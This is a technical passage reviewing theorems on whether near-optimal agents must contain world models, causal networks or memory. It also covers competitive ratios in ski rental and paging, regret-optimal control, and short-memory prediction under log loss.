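Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 observations for each combination of state and action. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the reported figure.

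An agent with a decent model can also have a δ close to 1. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.48 and the agent estimates it at 0.52. If the agent can choose between a goal of 50 successes in a row and one of 50 failures in a row, it will choose the successes. Its chance of achieving the goal is less than 2% of the benchmark's, so its normalized regret is about 0.98, even though its estimate is off by only 0.04. For deep goals, the worst-case premise therefore excludes almost any agent that learned from limited data.

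The experiment shows that the premise isn't necessary for recovering a model that is accurate on average. An agent that breaks the premise loses the guarantee for each individual transition, and a mean error of 0.031 doesn't show which transitions are badly wrong. The experiment is weaker evidence that capable agents have to contain world models, because these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and use it to choose their actions. The recovery procedure used only their policies, so the experiment tested whether an outsider could extract the model.

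*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem for a case between the average and the worst, in which the agent may exceed a regret limit on a small share of tasks. An outsider can still recover a partial world model, which covers only actions that reliably have their intended effect in the given state. If the tasks have a depth of 100 and the agent's regret exceeds 0.1 on at most 1% of them, the paper's formula gives at most about a 5% chance that an estimated probability is off by more than 0.075.

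The theorem assumes that failing one task makes the agent no more likely to fail another. This is doubtful for the gaps that matter most here, because an agent that has never encountered a certain transition will tend to fail every task that tests it. Those failures could easily fit within the permitted 1%.

### Every change to the environment

An agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without any information about which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues make this point by comparing their theorem with an earlier one about changing environments. If a machine's leaks and its gauge readings always change together, the transition probabilities predict both correctly, whichever is the cause. The direction of causation matters only if something changes one of them separately, for example if someone jams the gauge.

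In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that must cope with such changes. The paper describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and on the state of the environment.

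A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others. It may set the variable to a fixed value, shift it by a constant, or flip it from yes to no. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random with stated probabilities. The agent learns which mixture is in force and can adjust its policy, but it can't retrain. For every mixture σ, its expected utility must satisfy

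E[utility of the agent under σ] ≥ E[utility of the best policy under σ] − δ

Here δ is an ordinary difference in utility, not a proportion.

Richens and Everitt proved that if δ is zero, the agent's policies completely determine the network for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need very particular numbers, such as ones that make a variable change the spread of the utility but never its average. If δ is small but not zero, an outsider can recover an approximate network, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered diagram may lack some weak causal links.

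An example shows why an agent must contain so much if the bound holds under interventions. A machine develops a leak once in 10,000 runs. A leak always makes the gauge read high and causes a breakdown with probability 0.9. Nothing else affects the gauge or causes breakdowns. A controller reads the gauge and decides whether to shut the machine down. It scores 1 if it shuts down a machine that was about to break down or leaves any other machine running, and 0 otherwise.

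In normal operation, a controller that never shuts down loses only 0.00008 on average compared with one that responds to the gauge. But if an engineer creates a leak, the same controller is right 10% of the time and the benchmark is right 90%, so the controller's regret is 0.8. If the engineer instead jams the gauge at "high", a controller that shuts down whenever the gauge is high will almost always be wrong. To have low regret in all these conditions, a controller must treat the leak as the cause of the breakdown and the gauge as only a sign of it.

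Mixtures of interventions then reveal the probabilities. Suppose the engineer always creates a leak and, in a fraction w of the runs, also prevents the breakdown. The chance of a breakdown is then 0.9(1 − w), so a perfect controller will stop shutting the machine down once w passes 0.444. If leaks caused breakdowns only 60% of the time, the controller would stop at 0.167. An outsider can therefore work out how often leaks cause breakdowns by varying w until the controller's decision changes, much as Nayebi's threshold bets vary the odds.

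One fixed distribution would test the leak's consequences only once in 10,000 runs, but the engineer tests them every time by causing the leak. Interventions are less helpful when an effect is improbable even with its cause present. Suppose dust causes a breakdown with probability 0.001. A controller that treats dust as harmless goes wrong only in mixtures where a breakdown and no breakdown are almost equally likely, and it loses at most 0.001 there. A regret bound of 0.01 therefore allows it to miss the link. The either-or goals had the same limitation, since they could send an agent to a rarely visited state but revealed little about unlikely outcomes there.

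Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal network can find policies with small regret under every such change. The regret grows in proportion to the error in the network. Such a network is therefore both necessary and sufficient for small regret.

Simulations tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. The method recovered approximate networks from simulated policies with various levels of regret, and its error rates were compared with those of random guessing. Because each environment had only two hidden variables, the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show whether the method would be practical in a realistic environment.

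The premise is very demanding, and few real agents will meet it. A yes-or-no variable has four possible local rules: set it to yes, set it to no, flip it or leave it alone. Ten such variables give about a million combinations, even before counting mixtures of them, and the agent must have low regret under all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes must still contain some causal knowledge, though less than the full network.

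Telling the agent which change has occurred doesn't weaken the result. An agent that meets the bound without this information could also meet it by receiving the information and ignoring it, so anything an agent must contain when it is told the change is also required when it isn't told.

The theorem excludes decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, which include most of what a robot does. According to Yamin and colleagues, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of such decisions.

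### Environments the agent must identify for itself

Yamin and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, covers agents that nobody tells which version of an environment they are in. It also gives the level below which regret must fall before the agent's memory has to distinguish two versions that require different actions in the same state:

regret < ½ × (chance of reaching the state) × (discount) × (value gap)

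The chance is the lowest probability with which any near-optimal policy reaches the shared state. The discount makes later rewards count for less. The value gap is how much worse every wrong action in that state is than every right one. The regret must be below this threshold in every version and for every goal.

In the proof, an agent that takes a wrong action in the shared state with probability w has regret of at least w multiplied by the chance of reaching the state, the discount and the value gap. As in Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem, an agent whose memory is the same in both versions must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, so its regret in that version is at least the threshold.

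The threshold is very low for a rarely reached state. Suppose near-optimal policies reach the state with probability 0.001, at step 100, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a value gap of 1. The discount is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the threshold is about 0.00018. An agent with a worst-case regret of 0.001 may treat the two versions as the same, even though the bound holds for every version and every goal.

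Slightly lower regret doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. With a regret of 0.0001, the agent must distinguish the two versions to some extent, but it may still take a wrong action in 27% of the runs that reach the state. A regret below about 0.0000037 would be needed to guarantee that it chooses correctly in 99% of those runs.

The benchmark causes a further difficulty because Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each version separately, and such a policy in effect knows which version it is in. In their maze with swapped controls, an agent reaching the junction for the first time must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the versions, so no agent that doesn't already know the version can get below the threshold. The theorem applies only if the agent can find out which version it is in before it reaches the shared state, without losing much performance.

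The maze experiment is therefore more an illustration of the underlying idea than a direct test of the theorem. Agents with some memory reached the correct end of the maze in 75% to 88% of test runs, while an agent that received the maze version as an input and had no memory always succeeded. The agent with neither memory nor this information succeeded in only 19% of runs, well below the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm. It was often still at the junction when time ran out, so its training contributed to its failure, along with the lack of memory.

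The agents with memory were far from near-optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the classifier test described earlier still found the version in their internal states. Richens and colleagues similarly recovered world models from agents that the theorem doesn't cover.

Telling two versions apart is also much less than having a model of each. Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem, with a stronger premise, about when the agent's memory contains a model. If the memory contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a set of additional goals that test what happens at the next step, then it also contains an approximate model of the transitions from the current state, as far as those goals can test them. This premise already assumes predictive information, much as Nayebi's report bit does.

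In the maze, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next position at the junction from the agent's internal state and action. For one of the agents with memory, always guessing the most common next position was wrong 46% of the time, while the network was wrong 17% of the time. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than guessing.

### Worst case over what?

All these bounds take the largest regret over a set of cases, but the value of each case is an average. That value is the probability of success for a goal, and the expected utility for an intervention or a run in a hidden environment. Both average over everything that might happen within the case. The bounds are therefore worst-case only across cases, and a rare event within a case still counts only in proportion to its probability.

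The controller from the first section that never shuts its machine down shows how much depends on this.

| What counts as a case | Worst-case regret of always continuing |
|---|---|
| Each decision, with or without a fault | 1 |
| Each factory in a group with fault rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| The same factories, plus a trial in which someone causes a fault on purpose | 1 |

An evaluator could test the controller in a thousand factories and correctly report a worst-case regret of 0.001, even though the controller would miss every fault. Testing it in more factories of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a single trial with a deliberate fault would.

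The same applies to goals. Suppose a delivery robot ignores a hazard that ruins one delivery in 10,000. Its normalized regret is about 0.0001 on each delivery goal, so it satisfies a bound of 0.1 on all of them, however many destinations there are. But if the set of goals also includes getting away safely once the hazard has appeared, a robot that never reacts to the hazard fails that goal outright.

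To make a rare state count fully, the evaluator must evaluate it separately, either by creating it deliberately or by scoring the agent only from the moment it gets there. In the numerical example for Yamin and colleagues' theorem, suppose the agent has already seen the evidence it needs and scoring begins when it reaches the shared state. The chance of reaching the state is then 1 and there is no delay to discount, so the threshold rises from 0.00018 to 0.5.

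## When does it matter whether the shortfall is a difference or a ratio?

In their worst-case theorems, Richens and colleagues limit the proportion of the benchmark's value that an agent may lose, while Yamin and colleagues limit the difference in value. The choice hardly matters for many tasks. In an either-or goal such as "at most k" or "more than k" successes, the best chances of the two branches add up to 1, so the benchmark succeeds at least half the time. The ratio, or normalized regret, is the difference divided by the benchmark's chance of success, so it is at most twice the difference. An agent that loses 0.05 on such a goal has a normalized regret between 0.05 and 0.1.

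The choice between a difference and a ratio matters when the benchmark's value is tiny, because a shortfall that is negligible as a difference can then be most of that value.

### Goals that nearly always fail

Cifuentes uses goals of this kind in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The agent must either make a transition succeed r times in a row or see it fail s times in a row, and its first action commits it to one of the two. If the transition succeeds with probability p, the agent's best chance is p^r for the first option and (1−p)^s for the second, and both can be very small.

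When p = 0.3, r = 14 and s = 50, the successes have a chance of about 4.8 in 100 million and the failures about 1.8 in 100 million. An agent that chooses the failures falls short by only 3 in 100 million if the shortfall is measured as a difference, but by 62% if it is measured as a ratio.

With s still at 50 and r running from 1 to 50, an agent that always chose the successes, without any information about p, would never lose more than 0.7⁵⁰, or 1.8 in 100 million. A bound on the difference would have to be tighter than that to exclude this agent, but a bound on the ratio excludes it easily. At r = 15 the chance of the successes falls to 1.4 in 100 million, below the 1.8 for the failures, so a perfect agent switches to the failures between r = 14 and r = 15. The wrong choice loses 62% of the best available chance at r = 14 and 20% at r = 15. An agent that never randomizes and has a worst-case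 normalized regret of 0.1 must therefore switch at the same point, and an outsider who sees this can infer that p lies between 0.291 and 0.303.

The inference works because the two chances are equal when

r/s = ln(1−p) / ln p

With runs of up to n attempts, a perfect agent's choices determine this ratio to within 1/n. Converting the ratio into an estimate of p adds a logarithmic factor to the error, because the ratio changes little with p when p is small. Cifuentes obtains an error of at most 2 ln(n+1)/n for a perfect agent, and an error of the same order, log n / n, for deterministic agents with δ below one half. The error in Richens and colleagues' theorem shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. For a perfect agent and 10,000 attempts, Cifuentes's bound is 0.0018, compared with 0.005 from Richens and colleagues' bound for a transition of probability one half, but for 50 attempts Cifuentes's bound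 is weaker.

The new theorem also requires competence at simpler goals. A goal about the number of successes in 50 attempts, written out in full, has all 2⁵⁰ possible sequences as alternatives, while Cifuentes's goals have only two alternatives.

Such goals can also reveal rare transitions, which the earlier theorem handled badly. Suppose p is 0.001, and the agent must choose between one success at the first attempt and a long run of failures. The two are equally likely when the run is about 6,900 attempts long. An agent with a worst-case normalized regret of 0.1 must switch its choice near that length, which determines p to within about 1.3% of its value. These goals have a depth of about 14,000, whereas Richens and colleagues' formula needs a depth of about 222,000 to get within 10%. Measured as a difference, the shortfall from a wrong choice near the switch would be at most about 0.001.

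The premise is hard to check, though. On the goal with r = 14, even the best possible agent succeeds about once in 21 million attempts, so nobody could measure an agent's share of the optimum by counting successes. Training on such goals would also give an agent almost no successes to learn from. A difference bound does force the agent's policy to encode p if the bound also covers the "at most k" goals, where a wrong choice can greatly reduce the chance of success. The choice between a difference and a ratio therefore matters only for the goals with tiny chances of success.

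### Tossing a coin between the alternatives

An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two alternatives picks the better option half the time, so it gets at least half of the benchmark's chance whatever p is. Its worst-case normalized regret is at most one half, but its choices carry no information about p. No theorem based on two-branch goals can therefore apply to randomizing agents with δ of one half or more.

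Below one half, Cifuentes proved that the "at most k" goals still work. For n attempts, the error is at most

√[2p(1−p)L/n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)]

For a transition with probability one half and 50 attempts, this gives 0.12 when δ is 0.1 and 0.27 when δ is 0.49. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit. An agent that never randomizes has to commit entirely to one alternative, which is why Richens and colleagues could recover a model even from deterministic agents with a δ of 0.9.

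### A benchmark that knows the future

The competitive ratio usually compares an online algorithm, which acts while its input is still arriving, with a benchmark that sees the whole input in advance. With such a benchmark, whether an agent needs memory can depend on whether its shortfall is measured as a difference or a ratio.

A standard example is the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller.

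| Skier's policy | Largest difference from hindsight | Largest ratio to hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Always rent | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Buy on day 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Count the days and buy on day 10 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Buy each morning with probability 0.1, without counting | 9 | 1.9 |
| Draw a day from a suitable distribution and count up to it | 5.4 | 1.54 |

A skier who doesn't count the days is in the same situation every morning until buying skis, so without randomizing, the skier can only buy at once or never. If the shortfall is measured as a difference, buying at once is as good as any plan that doesn't randomize, but if it is measured as a ratio, buying at once is about five times worse than waiting until day 10. This is because the hindsight cost is small in short seasons, so the same extra cost produces a larger ratio.

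The skier must therefore count or randomize to get any ratio below 10, and must do both to get a ratio below 1.9.

The skier needs neither when every day has the same known chance of being the last. In that case, buying at once gives the lowest expected cost if the season lasts more than ten days on average, and never buying does otherwise.

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in paging. A computer keeps k pages of data in a fast memory, the cache. When a program requests a page that isn't there, a fault occurs, and the computer must load the page and usually evict another. The aim is to minimize the number of faults. *Competitive Paging Algorithms* (Fiat, Karp and colleagues, 2002) credits Sleator and Tarjan with showing that evicting the least recently used page causes at most k times as many faults as the best evictions in hindsight, apart from an additive constant, and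 that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller multiple. For the lower bound, suppose the program uses k + 1 pages. One page is always missing from the cache, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can request that page every time. With hindsight, one could evict the page whose next request is furthest away and have at most one fault in every k requests.

Evicting the least recently used page requires a record of the order in which the program used the pages. *Memory Versus Randomization in On-line Algorithms* (Raghavan and Snir, 1989) introduced an algorithm called RANDOM that keeps no record and evicts a page chosen at random. According to Narasimhan's *Topics in Algorithms*, RANDOM also guarantees a ratio of k. It can't guarantee less, because when the program stops using one page and starts using a new one, RANDOM keeps causing faults until it happens to evict the stale page.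 It has a 1 in k chance of doing so at each fault, so it needs k faults on average when one would be enough.

An algorithm that combines randomness with a little memory does far better. The marking algorithm of Fiat and colleagues marks each page when the program requests it, and evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room. When a request would bring the number of marked pages to k + 1, it erases all the marks except the newest. Its ratio is at most 2H(k), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is roughly ln k. Fiat and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio below H(k). In *More on Randomized On-line Algorithms for Caching*, Chrobak, Koutsoupias and Noga (2003) give the marking algorithm's ratio as 2H(k) − 1 and note that two algorithms that reach H(k) need a lot of memory and computation.

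With a cache of 100 pages, memory alone and randomness alone each guarantee a ratio of 100. Randomness guarantees a ratio of 9.4 when combined with one mark per page, and 5.2 with much more memory.

A ratio below k therefore requires an algorithm to randomize. Whether it also requires memory depends on what else the algorithm may do. Among algorithms that evict exactly one page per fault and treat all page names alike, one that keeps no records has no basis for choosing between cached pages, so it must be RANDOM. Any ratio below k therefore requires a record of the past within this class. An algorithm outside this class can store information in the cache itself. For example, flush-when-full empties the whole cache whenever it runs out of room. It guarantees a ratio of k without randomness or separate records, because the cache's contents show which pages the program has requested since the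 last flush.

### Why chance helps only against the worst case

Karger and Lin (2004), in *Advanced Algorithms*, describe a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms. Its expected cost under a known distribution of inputs is a weighted average of their expected costs. At least one of the deterministic algorithms must do as well as this average, so always using that algorithm is no worse than randomizing.

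The same reasoning fails for the worst case, because different algorithms have different worst inputs. This is why the controller that had no fault sensor did better in the worst case by tossing a coin than by making either fixed choice.

This protection depends on the adversary choosing the input without seeing how the coin lands. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues proved in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms* that randomness helps little against an adversary who can adapt to the algorithm's moves. In the paging example with k + 1 pages, such an adversary could look up which page is missing and request it.

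Computer scientists use the link between averages and worst cases to prove limits on all algorithms. Yao's principle, as Kuhn (2019) states it in *Algorithm Theory*, is that the best randomized algorithm's expected cost on its worst input is at least the best deterministic algorithm's expected cost under any chosen distribution of inputs. In paging, suppose the program requests one of k + 1 pages uniformly at random at each step. Every algorithm then has at least a 1 in k + 1 chance of a fault on each request, whatever it remembers. The hindsight optimum has about one fault in every (k + 1)H(k) requests, the average time it takes for all the pages to come up. Dividing the first fault rate by the second gives H(k), the limit that Fiat and colleagues found.

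Randomness can help an agent judged on a known average if its memory is limited. The argument that such an agent never needs chance picks one complete plan from the distribution, and that plan may need more memory than the randomized agent had. For example, buying skis each morning with probability 0.1 amounts to drawing a purchase day at random, but "buy on day 7" is a plan that requires counting. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that look identical but require different actions to reach the goal. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the goal, while one that acts at random eventually does.

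Randomization can greatly reduce the memory an algorithm needs. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of memory states, there are problems on which every deterministic algorithm with that many states does barely better than guessing, while a randomized algorithm with two states is almost always right.

### Low regret against a constant ratio

In the examples so far, both the difference and the ratio used a benchmark with hindsight. Low regret against the best fixed action conflicts with a bounded competitive ratio. Andrew and colleagues' most telling proof shows that this conflict remains even when the algorithm sees each cost before it acts and both measures penalize it for changing its action.

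A simplified version of the construction has two positions, home and away, and moving between them costs 1. In quiet periods, home costs 0 per round and away costs 0.5. In bad spells, these costs are swapped. An adversary can make a bad spell last up to 100 rounds, but the quiet periods are long enough that staying at home is the best fixed action.

If the algorithm leaves home during a spell, the adversary ends the spell at once. Moving away and back costs the algorithm 2, whereas staying would have cost 0.5 for that round, so its regret rises by 1.5. If the algorithm stays at home, the adversary lets the spell run for all 100 rounds. The algorithm's cost is then 50, while the hindsight benchmark moves away and back at a cost of 2. An algorithm with low regret must therefore stay at home through nearly every spell, which makes its ratio about 25. Longer spells make the ratio arbitrarily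 large.

The difference from the hindsight benchmark is also large, at 48 for every long spell. An algorithm that always stays at home has zero regret against the best fixed action and needs no information about the spells, but an algorithm must respond to the spells to achieve a small competitive ratio against the hindsight benchmark.

Andrew and colleagues also found a compromise for problems where the action is a single number. Their algorithm has a setting θ ≥ 1, a competitive ratio of 1 + θ, and regret over T rounds on the order of T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. With θ = √T, both grow as √T. The algorithm draws one random number at the start and, for each position, keeps track of the lowest possible cost of handling all the rounds so far and ending there.

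### Controllers that track a clairvoyant benchmark

Control engineers face the same choice of benchmark. They often describe a system's state by n numbers, which change with the control input and with outside disturbances such as wind. The cost adds up the squared deviations from the target and the squared control effort. According to *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020), the best fixed linear policy may have ten times the cost of the hindsight optimum, so a controller with low regret against that policy can still have a very poor cost ratio relative to the optimum.

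The two classical designs, H2 and H∞, use no benchmark. H2 minimizes expected cost under random disturbances, and H∞ minimizes the worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy, the sum of the squared disturbances. If the controller can observe the full state, both designs need only the current state and, where available, the current disturbance, so they store nothing about the past.

Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, instead minimized the worst-case difference in performance from a controller that knows every future disturbance. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, solved the same problem for systems that run indefinitely. Their controller adds a correction to the H2 design's input. It computes this correction from n further internal variables, which it updates with each new disturbance, so its actions depend on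 the whole past.

*Competitive Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) did the same for the ratio. Its controller is the H∞ design for an artificial system with 2n variables instead of n. The controllers for the difference and the ratio therefore both have extra internal state. The H∞ design for the original system is also a worst-case design, but it has no extra state and, unlike the other two, does not use the clairvoyant benchmark.

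*Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (Polatov and Sabag, 2026) helps explain why a controller needs memory when it is compared with a benchmark that sees k disturbances ahead. To keep the worst-case difference small, the controller tracks its own state, the benchmark's state k steps earlier, and the last k disturbances. Its current state alone doesn't show how well the benchmark would have done on the same disturbances, and so how much the controller has already lost relative to it. If the benchmark did equally well under all disturbances, the controller would not need to track the benchmark's performance, and the problem would reduce to ordinary worst-case control.

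The amount of extra information can be large. In one example, a warehouse has 40 stock levels and 24 possible levels of demand. The expected-reward design distinguishes 40 situations, while the regret-optimal design distinguishes 38,400 for k = 1 and 921,600 for k = 2.

Whether the regret-optimal controller does better depends on the demand. In one test, average demand switched between low and high without any signal to the controller. At moderate demand, the regret-optimal controller with k = 2 had a lower discounted cost (38.5) than the better of two expected-reward designs (45.2) and the worst-case design (51.4). At lower demand, the regret-optimal controller had a cost of 39.9, compared with 19.0 for an expected-reward design.

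These results are weaker than the necessity theorems because they show only that one optimal controller carries extra state. Another controller might do as well without it. In the ski-rental problem, one can check every policy that doesn't count days, but nobody has done the equivalent for these controllers.

Goel and Hassibi tested their competitive controller on a model of a Boeing 747 with four state variables. It guarantees a ratio of 1.77, the lowest possible, while the H2 design reaches 2.8 and the H∞ design 43.3 at some disturbance frequencies. Under purely random disturbances, the H2 design performed best on average and the competitive controller nearly matched it. Average performance in those conditions would therefore have given little evidence of which controller kept a record of the past.

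## What must a predictor contain if its log loss is nearly minimal?

A predictor with a log-loss gap of zero assigns the true probabilities, so it must distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for future observations. If the gap only has to be small, the predictor often needs to remember only the last few dozen observations.

### Perfect prediction

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort the possible histories of a process into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one as after the other. They prove that a memory which predicts as well as the full history cannot merge histories from different causal states. It may draw finer distinctions, but these don't improve the predictions. The causal states are therefore the smallest memory that predicts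 this well, and any other memory of the same size that does so differs only in how it labels them.

The proof relies on ignoring a relevant difference always increasing the log loss. Suppose the machine with the warning light breaks down within the hour with probability 0.9 after a flash and 0.1 otherwise, and half of all histories include a flash. A predictor that remembers the flash has an average loss of 0.325 nats. A predictor that forgets it can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.693 nats, which is 0.368 higher. Merging any histories with different outcome distributions also increases the loss, because the entropy of a mixture of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies.

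Under log loss, any difference in the probabilities affects the score. This isn't true of fair bets, so an agent could bet perfectly on Nayebi's hidden coin without any information about whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem needed a variety of games to make the memory match the posterior, but under log loss one prediction task is enough.

Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that the result depends on predicting futures of every length. If two histories have different implications only for the day after tomorrow, a predictor that has to forecast only one day ahead can merge them, but only if it can look up the history again later. A predictor that has only its memory and new observations must keep the distinction until it affects the forecast. The theorem also doesn't cover histories with probability zero, so two perfect predictors may treat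 those completely differently.

### How far a short memory goes

A small gap requires much less memory, as Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) showed in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. Their result depends on the mutual information I between past and future, which is how much knowing the past reduces the entropy of the future. Consider a predictor that sees only the last ℓ observations and states the true probabilities given those observations. Its average log-loss gap satisfies

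gap ≤ I/ℓ

A window of I/ε observations is therefore enough for a gap of at most ε.

The idea of the proof is that if the predictor with the short window does worse than one that knows the whole past, the next observation must carry information about events from before the window. That observation then enters the window, where the predictor can use it.

The ℓ observations after any given moment together carry at most I nats of information about everything before that moment. By the chain rule for information, this total is the sum of the information about that earlier past that each observation adds to what the previous ones in the group provide. At each of these ℓ steps, the predictor's window reaches back at least to the given moment, so its gap is no larger than the information the new observation adds. The ℓ gaps therefore sum to at most I and average at most I/ℓ.

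In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each observation depends only on the current state. The past can influence the future only through that state, so with n hidden states I is at most ln n. For 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 6.93 nats, so by the bound a window of about 69 observations is enough for a gap of 0.1 nats. This window length is the same whether the hidden state changes at almost every step or stays the same for a million steps.

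Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats the same n bits forever. A predictor doesn't have to look back a full cycle, because a short run of recent bits usually shows where in the cycle the process is. In a typical random sequence of 1,024 bits, the last 20 identify the position about 99.9% of the time.

Some sequences are much harder to predict perfectly. Suppose the cycle consists of 1,023 zeros followed by a one. Each of the 1,024 positions is a separate causal state, and a perfect predictor has to count the zeros. A predictor that sees only the last 69 observations can't tell where it is in the cycle when all of them are zeros. The best it can do is to give a one a 1 in 955 chance at every step until the next one appears. Its average gap is still only 0.0077 nats, less than a tenth of what the theorem allows.

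For some processes the theorem's bound is nearly exact. Sharan and colleagues describe a process that emits random bits and then repeats the first few of them. Suppose it emits 90 random bits, repeats the first 10, and starts again with new random bits. Each repeated bit first appeared 90 steps earlier, so a predictor with a window of 89 observations just misses it. The predictor therefore assigns probability 1/2 to 10 predictable bits in every 100. Each of them adds ln 2 to its loss, for an average gap of 0.0693 nats, which one more observation would eliminate. Past and future share 6.24 nats of information on average, so the theorem's limit for a window of 89 is 0.0701 nats.

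For this process, an average gap below 0.0693 proves that the predictor at least sometimes carries information across 90 steps, but a gap of 0.07 does not. Sharan and colleagues also proved that, for any number n of hidden states above some minimum, some hidden Markov models require a window proportional to (ln n)/ε, so a much shorter window cannot be enough in general.

### What the short window leaves out

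A predictor with a short window can still need to store a great deal of knowledge. If the observations are bits, a table with one row for each possible window of 69 observations has about 6 × 10²⁰ rows. Sharan and colleagues showed that the data needed to learn such a predictor can also grow exponentially with the window's length. If a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems is true, no efficient algorithm can learn from much less data when there are many possible symbols.

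Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, studied how small the gap can be when the predictor must learn from a single series of n observations. For hidden Markov models with a fixed number of states and symbols, the best achievable gap is proportional to (log n)/n. Their method averages over the possible sequences of hidden states instead of using a fixed window. Earlier methods based on short windows had achieved only 1/log n. Ignoring constant factors, a million observations would give a gap of about 0.07 with short windows and 0.00001 with the new method.

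The mutual information can also be far smaller than the memory that perfect prediction requires. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that it is a lower bound on that memory, and Sharan and colleagues cite cases in which the memory is exponentially larger. Reducing a small gap to zero can therefore require much more memory, even if past and future share little information.

Sharan and colleagues see their theorem as good news for tasks such as financial forecasting, where average error is what matters. They see it as a kind of negative result for language, because a predictor that sees only short passages can have a low average error even though no single short passage contains the main message of a story. They conclude that average error is a poor measure for training and evaluating systems meant to capture long-range structure.

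They suggest scoring the predictor only at selected steps, as in a question-answering test, so that easy predictions elsewhere can't offset its failures there. A compromise would be to score every step but give more weight to less common observations, because guessing words like "a" and "the" counts for too much in the ordinary average. They also warn that similar theorems may hold for reweighted measures. In the cycle of zeros, scoring only the steps where a one appears would raise the short-window predictor's gap from 0.0077 to 6.9 nats.

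### From log loss to regret

To compare log loss with regret, suppose someone uses the predictor's probabilities to make Nayebi's threshold bets, which are choices between receiving 1 if an event happens and receiving λ for certain. The event has true probability p and the predictor assigns it probability q, so the person bets on the event if q is above λ. The same rule applies to precautions. A precaution that costs λ times the damage it would prevent is worth taking when the probability of the damage is above λ.

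The person chooses wrongly only if λ lies between p and q, and then the regret is |p − λ|. The log-loss gap is a weighted sum of this regret over all thresholds:

Log-loss gap = ∫ |p − λ| · 1/[λ(1−λ)] dλ, with λ running between p and q

To check this for q below p, rewrite the integrand as p/λ − (1−p)/(1−λ). Integrating from q to p gives

p · ln(p/q) + (1−p) · ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]

This is the KL divergence for a yes-or-no event. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, derive the formula for any weights. If every threshold has weight 1, the integral is ½(p − q)², or half the squared error.

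The logarithmic weights are spread evenly on the log-odds scale, ln[λ/(1−λ)]. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001 therefore have almost the same total weight as those between 0.5 and 0.91. Under squared error, the lower range has less than 1% of the weight of the upper range.

A small log-loss gap also limits the regret in more general decisions. Suppose the outcome follows the distribution P, the predictor outputs Q, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the action that would be best if Q were correct, and its choice doesn't affect the outcome. Let D be the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all outcomes y. Replacing P with Q changes the expected reward of any action by at most D/2. The agent may therefore overrate its chosen action by up to D/2 and underrate the best action by up to D/2, so its regret is at most D.

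Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that D is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. For a yes-or-no event, it follows from the threshold formula. The weight 1/[λ(1−λ)] is never below 4, so the divergence is at least 4 × ½(p − q)², and D equals 2|p − q|. Averaging over situations then gives

average regret ≤ √(2ε)

where ε is the average log-loss gap.

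This guarantee is weak unless the gap is very small. The predictor with a window of 69 observations and a gap of 0.1 nats could lead to a regret of up to 0.45. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, the gap must be at most 0.00005. For 1,024 hidden states, the short-memory theorem then requires a window of about 139,000 observations instead of 69.

The square root is unavoidable for some decisions. If an event has probability 0.51 and the predictor assigns it slightly less than 0.5, the log-loss gap is only about 0.0002 nats. On a fair bet, the agent will choose the wrong side and lose 0.02, almost exactly the most the bound allows. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) proves that no bound proportional to the gap can hold at a single fixed threshold. But proportional bounds are possible if the threshold varies smoothly across decisions. With evenly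 spread thresholds, the average regret is at most a quarter of the log-loss gap, because log loss gives every threshold a weight of at least 4.

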